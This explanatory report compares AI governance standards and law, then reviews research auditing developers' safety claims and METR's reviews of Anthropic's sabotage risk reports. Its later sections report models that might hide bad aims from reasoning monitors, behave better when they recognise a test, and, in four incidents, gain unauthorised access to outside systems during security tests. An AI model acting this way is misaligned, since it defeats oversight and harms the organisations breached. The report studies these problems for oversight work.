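NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* shows its gaps more clearly. It covers the 19 categories and puts a dash beside 8 of them, including all four under Manage. This makes sense because an impact assessment describes what a system might do to people, while others are responsible for reducing the harm. A vendor that has only assessed the impact of its triage assistant can see from the dashes that it still has to decide what to do about missed emergencies.

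Both this table and Microsoft's cite drafts of the ISO standards, so readers have to check that the clauses still match the published editions. Maintaining a crosswalk involves more than checking edition numbers. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, maps its advice to 17 outside frameworks. In November, Soldani confirmed that each cited standard and law was the current edition, but stated that this check did not cover what each one requires or the mapping itself. Most crosswalks don't include a record of which of these checks someone has made.

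### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show conformity with the AI Act

The AI Act is a binding law that regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose. It bans some uses and puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law (Annex I) and AI for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement and the triage of emergency patients. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

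ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the organisation. Suppose the triage vendor also sells a program that predicts how many bandages a hospital will need. One certificate can cover the management system behind both products, but under the AI Act the triage assistant is high-risk and the bandage program is hardly regulated. An auditor who finds the vendor's policies, roles and reviews in order has not examined whether the assistant's training data meet Article 10 or whether a nurse can overrule the assistant, as Article 14 requires.

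Dhiman (2026) argues in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that crosswalks tend to hide such differences because they compare controls and leave out each document's purpose. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance. A control that applies to the whole organisation needs supplementary records about the particular system. A legal article may need several ISO controls, each of which may also contribute to other articles.

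The documents also determine risk in different ways. The AI Act classifies risk largely from a list, while organisations measure it in context under the AI RMF and keep assessing and reducing it under ISO/IEC 42001. The triage assistant would therefore still be high-risk in law even if years of use showed that it almost never missed an emergency. Dhiman recommends recording the assessment under each document separately, so that a good test result never cancels a legal duty.

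Dhiman, a technical program manager, is the sole author of this conceptual study. It relies on a selection of documents, assumes a large company that runs its software in the cloud, and tests nothing in a real organisation. These limits barely weaken the argument that the three documents are not equivalent, because anyone can check it against the texts. The paper's other main proposal, a shared library of controls and evidence for all three, needs practical testing more. Dhiman leaves measuring the reduction in duplicated work to future research.

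Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026), in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, reach the same conclusion about AI that matches people to jobs. They propose using an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to find bias and prepare for the AI Act, but say that completing the catalogue does not by itself establish conformity. They add that ISO/IEC 42001 can support governance but does not remove duties that apply to the product.

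### Harmonised standards and presumption of conformity

The AI Act provides a different route from a standard to the law. The European Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act's requirements. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has legal effect only once that reference is published. A system that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which an authority can still rebut.

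A harmonised standard normally contains an annex, labelled ZA, with a table that pairs its clauses with the legal requirements they cover. The table has the same form as other crosswalks, but the standard was written to fit the law, and the Commission reviews the result. A vendor's crosswalk compares two finished documents, and nobody has to approve it.

The European Commission's request for the AI standards limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". If a standard deals with logs but not with human oversight, a provider that follows it must still show in some other way that people can oversee the system. A careful reader will therefore check the annex as well as the standard's title.

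A presumption of conformity is also a rule about who has to prove what, so it doesn't change how often the triage assistant misses emergencies. It gives a hospital some reason for confidence if the standard requires good tests and the vendor carried them out, but the hospital would still want to see the results.

### Where the European standards and deadlines stand

CEN and CENELEC are late with the AI standards, which were originally due in April 2025 and later postponed to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In October 2025, the two organisations decided to let AI standards skip the final formal vote if a public enquiry on the draft went well, a measure they called exceptional and temporary (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). When a standard skips the vote, its drafters address comments from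 the enquiry only in the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that commenters already pointed out.

EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, was the first standard to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as a clearer way to show conformity, especially with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The announcement called EN 18286 a harmonised standard, but the Commission did not publish its reference until October. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

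Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, but it was written for the AI Act. A triage vendor that follows it still needs other grounds for saying that its data are representative or that the assistant is accurate enough. Some standards on such subjects are unfinished. For instance, CEN-CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, entered enquiry in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027.

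Meanwhile, the European Union has postponed the obligations through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. The requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Dhiman, one of the stated reasons for the delay was that the standards were slow to arrive.

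The Omnibus paused only part of the AI Act; other parts already apply, and new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. But a vendor that now advertises its triage assistant as "AI Act compliant" is referring to requirements for high-risk systems that nobody can yet enforce against it. For most of those requirements, following the standards does not yet give a presumption of conformity.

### What published coverage figures count

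Companies that sell compliance tools publish percentages for how much of one document another covers. These companies are not authorities on the law, but their figures are useful examples because each is calculated differently.

TheArtOfService's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 vs EU AI Act*, a page from a commercial database of compliance mappings, shows "100% coverage" and no gaps at the top. Further down, it lists ISO/IEC 42001 as providing evidence for 17 of the AI Act's 43 controls, or 39.5 per cent. The company explains that the first figure is the share of the 38 ISO controls with at least one candidate match in the Act before any review, while the second is the share of the Act's controls that remain matched after a review. The first figure would be 100 per cent even if all 38 ISO controls matched the same article of the Act.

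The page also states that 45 ISO controls have no direct equivalent in the AI Act, which is impossible because the standard has only 38 controls. Read alone, the headline and that sentence would give a buyer opposite impressions of the standard and the Act.

Even 17 of 43 is probably too high. One of the 17 is Article 10, on data, which TheArtOfService pairs with an ISO control on defining data-quality requirements and verifying that the data meet them. Article 10 also requires that the data be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and be examined for possible biases, so meeting the control does not establish compliance with the article. For example, the triage vendor could satisfy the control by requiring every record to have a date and a diagnosis and verifying that they all do, even if the records include no one over 70.

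An AI model made these judgements. The company then had each candidate pair challenged, but this review removed none of the 88 in this comparison. In TheArtOfService's *AI governance*, the same kind of review rejected 9 of 41 candidate pairs between the AI RMF and the AI Act. Either sound pairs or a weak review could explain why none of the 88 were removed. The company does publish both directions of each comparison and says that a crosswalk does not make an organisation compliant.

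Microsoft's table pairs all 72 subcategories of the AI RMF with something in ISO/IEC 42001, while TheArtOfService counts only 34 of them (47 per cent) as already evidenced by work on the ISO standard.

Coverage figures also depend on how many items a law is divided into. *EU AI Act* (Saxton, 2026) maps a set of AI adoption controls to the Act, which it divides into 31 items instead of 43. The controls meet 17 items directly and 13 partly, and Saxton deliberately leaves one out of scope. Counting only direct matches gives 55 per cent coverage, and counting partial matches in full gives 97 per cent. Saxton reports the two groups separately, states who drafted and reviewed the mapping and when, and gives a confidence level for each item, so readers can see where to start checking.

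In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they extended SPDX, a standard format for listing software components, to support an AI bill of materials, which is a machine-readable inventory of the models and datasets in a system. They report that the format aligns with more than 40 subclauses of eight IEEE standards on ethical design, which they put at over 90 per cent coverage. It can also represent 13 of 14 pieces of information that the AI Act requires when providers register systems, but not the parties involved in testing.

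These figures measure whether the format has a place for the information. A field for a safety assessment counts towards the score even if a company fills it carelessly or leaves it empty. Some of the matches rely on free-text fields, which can hold almost anything. Members of the team that built the format made the comparison. They chose the clauses most relevant to software supply chains, so the 90 per cent figure does not cover everything in the IEEE standards.

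The paper also reports that when a large software company tried the format, automated tools could fill only 40 per cent of the fields for third-party models. A format can have fields for information that its records lack, so "over 90 per cent alignment" does not mean that any product meets 90 per cent of an ethical standard. The format may still be a clear improvement as a common way for developers to record facts, since practitioners the team interviewed described current records of AI systems as ad hoc and insufficient.

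### Standards that readers have to buy

A reader needs both texts to check any of these pairs. Microsoft's table prints the AI RMF items in full but gives only the titles of the ISO clauses. NIST publishes its framework for free, while ISO sells its standards and holds the copyright. A patient group or journalist who wants to judge the row on safety must therefore buy ISO/IEC 42001. For its own list of tables, NIST requires that the other document be free to use online, yet the list includes several tables for standards that ISO sells.

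The problem is more serious when a standard has legal effect. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled for two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, and annulled the European Commission's refusal to give them access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court held that such standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them, since people need to be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others.

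The ruling concerned access to documents held by the Commission and did not make every standard free. It does not help with access to ISO/IEC 42001, which is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Its reasoning should apply to EN 18286 now that the Official Journal refers to that standard, but readers ordinarily still have to buy the text. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), offers EN 18286 for sale and still labels it "Not Harmonized", so the entry is not a reliable guide to the standard's legal status. The Greek standards body's website has an October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), which may differ from the final text.

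Readers also have trouble finding out how the standards were developed. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to ensure more openness in the organisations that write them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Someone who disagrees with a threshold in a standard needs to know what the final clause says, who proposed the threshold and what the alternatives were.

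### What crosswalks are useful for

Crosswalks can save a lot of work. ISO's management-system standards share a structure and much of their wording, so a company certified for information security already has procedures for training, document control and internal audits that it can extend to AI. Many of the paired clauses on these topics are nearly equivalent, and auditing the same procedure twice would add little.

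A crosswalk can also help a company reuse evidence. In an example from Dhiman, a hospital uses an AI system to sort medical images so that radiologists see urgent cases first. The system's provider carries out one risk assessment and one set of clinical tests, and links the records of both to the AI Act, the AI RMF and the ISO standards. Without the crosswalk, legal, security and engineering teams might each commission their own assessment and tests, and the results could conflict.

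The reused evidence has to support a different claim each time. Suppose the triage vendor links its test on 3,000 emergencies to all three documents. For ISO/IEC 42001, the report helps show that the vendor tests its products as its procedures require, and a report of a failed test would show that equally well. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, the reported accuracy matters, and so does whether it is suitable for the assistant's purpose. For Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF, someone also has to compare the remaining risk with a stated tolerance and show that the assistant can fail safely, for example by sending a patient to a nurse when the vital signs are missing. The vendor can use the crosswalk to find where to file the report, but still has to write a separate warrant for each claim.

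## Studies of the safety claims in developers' public reports

When a developer releases a general-purpose model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Researchers have begun to check these cards by picking out a conclusion, finding the evidence offered for it and asking what connects the two. How much they can find depends partly on what the law requires developers to disclose.

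### What developers must report, and to whom

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list of signatories. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date the duties took effect, with the Commission's enforcement powers following a year later.

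The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to write a Model Report before they put a covered model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In a safety case, the justification would be the warrant, and the conditions would be some of its possible defeaters. Signatories must also explain how they ran and scored their tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test so that others can interpret the results independently. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that the justification has been seriously undermined.

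But the full report goes to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

California relies more on publication. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

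| Information | Full report to the EU's AI Office | Public summary under the EU code | Public report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | All relevant test results | High-level description | Summary |
| Why the risk is acceptable | Detailed justification | Not specified | Not specified |
| What would overturn that judgement | Foreseeable conditions | Not specified | Not specified |
| Examples from the tests | At least five per test | Not specified | Not specified |
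| Role of outside evaluators | Their access, and any available reports | Not specified | Extent of their involvement |

A developer could therefore publish everything in the last two columns without explaining how the results support the conclusion. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that SB 53 doesn't directly require outside evaluation either. A developer that didn't use outside evaluators only has to say that it didn't.

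### Strong test results and a missing warrant

In June 2025, before SB 53 became law, Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to explain why their test results indicated safety. The essay, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives OpenAI's o3 and biological weapons as one example.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. That ability would have put them in its high-risk category, so OpenAI was claiming that o3 fell just short of that category.

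The evidence included four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI described one as reaching saturation, meaning that o3 did so well that the test could hardly measure further improvement. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts.

A reader who saw only these results would probably guess that o3 *could* help a novice. OpenAI may have had a good reason to think otherwise, such as that a written test doesn't measure the manual skill a novice lacks in a laboratory. That warrant is plausible, and OpenAI could have backed it with a study of how novices manage practical work with the model's help. But it didn't say how it reached its conclusion or what results would have changed its mind.

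Without a warrant, o3's test results count slightly against the claim. Suppose that 9 in 10 models that can help a novice would do this well, as would 6 in 10 models that can't. These results would then be one and a half times as likely from a model that can help a novice as from one that can't.

The other companies' reports had similar gaps. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area because it did not consistently help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. The only results it shared came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for stronger safeguards and repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which might have been above the threshold. That comparison does not show that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, because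 both models could have been above it.

OpenAI said that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but it didn't say what score would have been sufficient. One of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70 per cent of the challenges. AI Lab Watch finds Google DeepMind's hacking scores low enough to suggest safety, although the company didn't publish the thresholds it used.

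The essay is one critic's reading and gives no count of the unsupported claims in each report. But its argument about o3 depends little on the critic's judgement, since anyone can check that the explanation is missing from the card.

### Tests that underestimate a model

The essay's other complaint is about elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can during a test. A developer might withhold a tool that real users would have, or stop after one attempt. Low scores would then be weak evidence of what the model could do for a determined user.

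For example, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research tasks. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Repeated attempts can produce such a jump because a model that solves a task on 15 per cent of independent attempts has an 80 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten. Whether ten attempts are a fair test depends on the task. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the fastest, but a novice may be unable to tell which of ten laboratory protocols is right.

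Meta's hacking tests had a more basic fault, which was that they understated what models could do. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5 to 100 per cent.

AI Lab Watch describes its examples as cherry-picked and says that too little information is public for a systematic analysis. The examples show that elicitation can completely change a result, so readers cannot judge whether a low score is reassuring when a report omits the test conditions.

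### Scoring reports on chemical and biological tests

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They assessed the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed at the time. Their criteria came from STREAM, a standard they had all helped write, which lists what a report should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

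Two analysts usually scored each test separately, and then all three authors settled the disagreements. They also sent their scores to the companies for comment. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, even partly.

The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, so it overstates how well each one did. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Claude's best result was 11 of 23, and Gemini's was 5 of 19. No report gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Stein-Perlman had complained about the second omission.

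Reed and colleagues also filled in some of the missing details. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When the researchers added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the comparisons was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

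The format of a test can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of troubleshooting in virology, using a format with one correct answer per question. The test's makers later used their recommended format, in which a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. OpenAI's figures were accurate, but a reader would have concluded from them that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

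Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. The test was also so short that a model that would answer 60 per cent of such questions correctly in the long run could easily score anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent by chance.

STREAM measures disclosure, so a report could meet every criterion and still describe a dangerous model. The sample was small, and some of the scoring relied on judgement. But these reports were among the most detailed available, so their gaps are unlikely to be the worst in the industry.

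### Who did the testing, and on what terms

Readers of an evaluation report need to know the evaluator's circumstances as well as how the test was done. An evaluator who has two days with a model and hopes for another contract may find less than one who has two months and no such hopes. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) checked whether evaluation reports disclose these circumstances.

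One study scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and by outside evaluators, on nine components. A report got 2 for describing a component comprehensively, 1 for a minimal description and 0 for none. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest for describing their own limitations (1.30) and what they had tested (1.25). They scored far lower for describing the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how a company chose its evaluators and who paid them.

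Twelve of the 20 reports gave details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background. Seven mentioned access or resources, and none of these received more than the minimal score. Only three covered the selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even these tended to describe the people who supplied human scores for comparison rather than the evaluators.

None of the reports said when its findings would go out of date, for instance after further training of the model. The EU code now asks for something similar in the full report to the AI Office.

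The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the evaluation, so a report that says nobody reviewed its methods, and justifies this, gets full marks for that component. Omissions lower a report's score, but they don't imply that the evaluation was biased. One of the ten experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed attributed such omissions partly to lack of time and partly to a belief that the technical details are enough on their own. But readers who don't know who paid for an evaluation can't allow for any bias the funding may have caused.

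### Tracing the claims in the GPT-5 system card

The studies so far used checklists. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, a 2026 workshop paper by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, instead traced individual claims. Two annotators read OpenAI's 60-page GPT-5 system card from August 2025 and, with a third expert, agreed on 74 claims. The card doesn't list any requirements, so they worked out which one each claim seemed meant to satisfy and arrived at 22 requirements.

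For some of these requirements they drew diagrams based on Toulmin's model of argument. The simplest has three boxes. The top box contains the conclusion, "GPT-5 is fair". The middle one contains the strategy, "Benchmarking model biases", and the bottom one contains the evidence, a result on BBQ, which is a set of questions designed to reveal social biases.

Every box in the diagram is filled in and connected to the next, but the middle one only names an activity. It doesn't explain why a good result on BBQ would mean that a model is fair to a job applicant or a patient. The card doesn't define fairness, and other researchers have found that BBQ needs extra questions to capture biases specific to Korea. Under the notation's rules, a conclusion fails if evidence is missing, but not if its connection to the evidence is weak.

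The annotators also wrote "GPT-5 shall be fair". According to the paper, OpenAI named the benchmark and gave the raw results. If OpenAI meant only to report a score on BBQ, the evidence fully supports that modest claim. The reconstruction is what a reader might infer from the card, and OpenAI would not necessarily defend it.

The evidence was spread very unevenly across the requirements. Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned the requirement that GPT-5 should have little or no chemical or biological capability, while fairness and support for multiple languages had one each. Some imbalance is sensible, because a biological weapon could do far more harm than a poor translation.

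The diagram for the chemical and biological requirement shows a more serious weakness. OpenAI treated the two dangers together, but Khuu and colleagues separated them into two branches. The biological branch had several strategies of its own, while the chemical branch had one assessment against a threshold and otherwise depended on safeguards that also supported the biological branch. Those shared safeguards made up half of all the evidence, so a single way around them could weaken both branches.

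Safeguards can only make a capability harder for users to reach, so they also can't show that a model lacks it. The evidence may therefore fit the requirement the annotators wrote down less well than it fits a different claim, that GPT-5 is unlikely to give dangerous help to the public. Tracing the links reveals such a mismatch, but only OpenAI can say which claim it meant to make.

The paper covers only one card, and other annotators might have divided it into 60 or 90 claims. But the team linked each claim to the original text and released its material, so readers can check each decision.

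### What a transparency score measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers far more companies in less depth. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14.

The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but these figures are not directly comparable. The 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. The researchers also made several indicators stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and the set of companies changed. Part of the decline is still real, since some companies stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reports how much computing power it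 used in training.

A company's total score is a poor guide to whether its safety claims are supported. Several indicators concern matters such as water use and the company's organisation chart, so IBM's 95 doesn't mean that 95 per cent of its safety claims are supported. A few indicators are relevant to tracing, including whether outsiders could rerun the risk tests with published code and prompts, and whether the company has measured the effect of its safeguards.

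Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish test results but often give too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects memory or ability. Memorised answers would make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous capabilities, but could make it look safer than it is on a test of safe behaviour.

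### Audits from 2026, and the newest cards

Work published in 2026 has focused on how to audit such documents. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sorts safety claims into five types, lists what a reader would need to evaluate each, and concludes that reproducibility fails most often for the most consequential claims. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) scores a claim from 0 to 4 in each of eight categories, including the threat, the test, the threshold and the remaining risk. It separately labels how much confidence the evidence deserves, because a well-organised document may rest on evidence that outsiders cannot inspect.

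Samadi tries the method on one passage, OpenAI's promise to publish information about its tests before major releases. He gives the promise 3 out of 4 for its scope but only 2 for its evidence about capabilities, because OpenAI says it will publish results but doesn't describe any methods. This is a single author's demonstration, and it doesn't show how current system cards would score.

The larger studies don't establish whether the cards from autumn 2026 have repaired the faults either, because they cover older reports. The reports in *Audit Cards* end in February 2025, the STREAM comparison covers spring 2025, and the GPT-5 card dates from August 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, but length alone is weak evidence that the faults have been repaired. According to Khuu and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 has 5 pages and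 Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6 has more than 200.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) still called for clearer commitments about what developers will disclose and for guarantees that they can't block publication of evaluators' findings. Readers of a new card can look for details that were missing in 2025, including a sample question, the number of attempts the model had, the terms on which outsiders tested it, and above all a result that would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion.

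### Why developers withhold detail

Developers have good reasons to leave some of this out. A sample question about a pathogen, or an account of how testers elicited a model's full capabilities, might give an attacker useful information. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models and make the test unreliable. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that detailed reports take more work and could make developers less willing to give outsiders any access.

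SB 53 permits developers to withhold information for most of these reasons. A developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

Reed and colleagues suggest ways to disclose more without much added risk. A developer could publish one question with the name of the pathogen blacked out. It could also show its elicitation methods to an independent party, which would publicly confirm that the methods followed good practice. STREAM gives credit for such confirmation.

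Secrecy is harder to justify for the warrant, since OpenAI could have explained why o3's results didn't amount to dangerous help without revealing any test questions. AI Lab Watch thinks this should be easy. Reed and colleagues are more sympathetic, because a company may weigh many kinds of evidence together and find it hard to specify in advance which combination would change its mind. They still recommend publishing an indicative set of warning signs, which the company could revise later. That seems a fair compromise, because readers have little reason to be reassured by a company's results if it can't name any that would have worried it.

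### What outsiders can and cannot show

All these studies examine public documents, so they can show that a developer hasn't published support for a claim, but the developer may still have that support in its files. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which proposes limits on the safety claims that developers draw from tests, therefore treats published evidence as the best available basis for an audit, though an incomplete one.

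A claim can also be true even when its published evidence does not support it. Meta had used its hacking tests to rule out dangerous capabilities, but the jump from 5 to 100 per cent showed that the tests could not rule them out. Even so, according to AI Lab Watch, the model did not have those capabilities.

A missing explanation should worry a reader more when developers usually publish the explanations they have. Suppose a reader is initially 80 per cent sure that a developer has a sound warrant, and that developers without one publish nothing. If developers publish half of their sound warrants, finding none should lower the reader's confidence to 67 per cent. If they publish 90 per cent, it should lower it to 29 per cent. Stronger disclosure norms would therefore make a missing explanation better evidence that the developer has no sound warrant.

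The same norms would give developers a reason to fill the gaps with text rather than evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, warns that developers might present a high score for complete reporting as proof of a rigorous test. Someone has to see the unpublished material to find out whether a sound warrant exists, as the research organisation METR has done in its reviews of developers' risk reports. SB 53 at least requires a developer that redacts a report to keep the full version for five years.

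## Independent reviews of developers' risk reports

Since 2025, Anthropic has shared some unpublished files with METR, a non-profit research organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR has used these files to review Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and argues for that estimate.

In several of these reviews, METR graded separately whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR believed the claim. METR can therefore accept a claim while rejecting the argument for it, as it did in May 2026.

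### The 2025 pilot

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on bad aims of their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine routes to harm, including sabotage of safety research and of government decisions. Its argument relied on three claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted across conversations. The evidence included capability tests, an audit of the model's behaviour and observations of models already in use.

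According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the unredacted report, a critique by another team at Anthropic and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability.

One checklist item concerned the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but it is less reliable evidence if training has rewarded the model for making it look innocent. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the public report could not have found this mistake because they had no access to the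 training records.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of them. One of the remaining significant issues was METR's argument that a model might have bad aims without ever writing about them, so their absence from its written reasoning was weaker evidence of good aims than Anthropic assumed.

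METR had few ways to check whether Anthropic's answers were true, so a developer determined to mislead it might well have succeeded. It planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but interviewed only one, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into its models.

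### Evidence carried over from an earlier model

Anthropic applied the pilot's conclusion beyond Claude Opus 4, to Claude Opus 4.1 and to future models within a stated scope. The triage vendor would do the same if it sold version 2.1 of its assistant based on version 2's test report. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it is sound only if the two versions are alike in the ways that matter to the argument.

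When a developer uses evidence about an older model to argue that a new one isn't capable of something, it needs an upper limit on how much more capable the new model is. For this, Anthropic relied partly on estimates of *effective compute*, the computation that would be needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. It redacted these estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR considered the redactions appropriate, but said they were the only ones that mattered to its assessment. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment that the evidence about Opus 4 also covers Opus 4.1.

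A claim that a model can't do something is easier to extend to weaker models than a claim about its goals. If the most capable model can't do a researcher's job, the less capable ones can't either. But a weaker model may have worse goals if something went wrong in its training. To extend a claim about goals, the developer also has to show that it trained both models in similar ways and that its tests would have detected bad goals in the earlier one.

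Differences can build up when each model is compared only with its predecessor, as they can when medical devices are compared this way. If every new model used 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fifth successor would use 7.6 times as much as the model originally examined.

Anthropic used this type of argument again in its risk report of August 2026. It claimed, among other things, that experience with earlier models makes severe, unknown misalignment (a model having aims that conflict with its developer's) unlikely in the new ones. Anthropic listed an obvious way this argument could fail among the report's limitations, since capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also made separate claims about how it trained the new models and how they behaved in tests.

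### Claude Opus 4.6 and incidents nobody had noticed

In February 2026, Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

In March, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It disagreed most about the tests for bad aims, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than at other times. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and thought there might be more.

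METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model. The evidence also covers only incidents that somebody has noticed, and later events showed how long one can go unnoticed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests that were meant to be offline but had an internet connection by mistake. Anthropic announced three of the cases in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. That set contained the fourth case, which dated from January and involved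 an early version of Opus 4.6.

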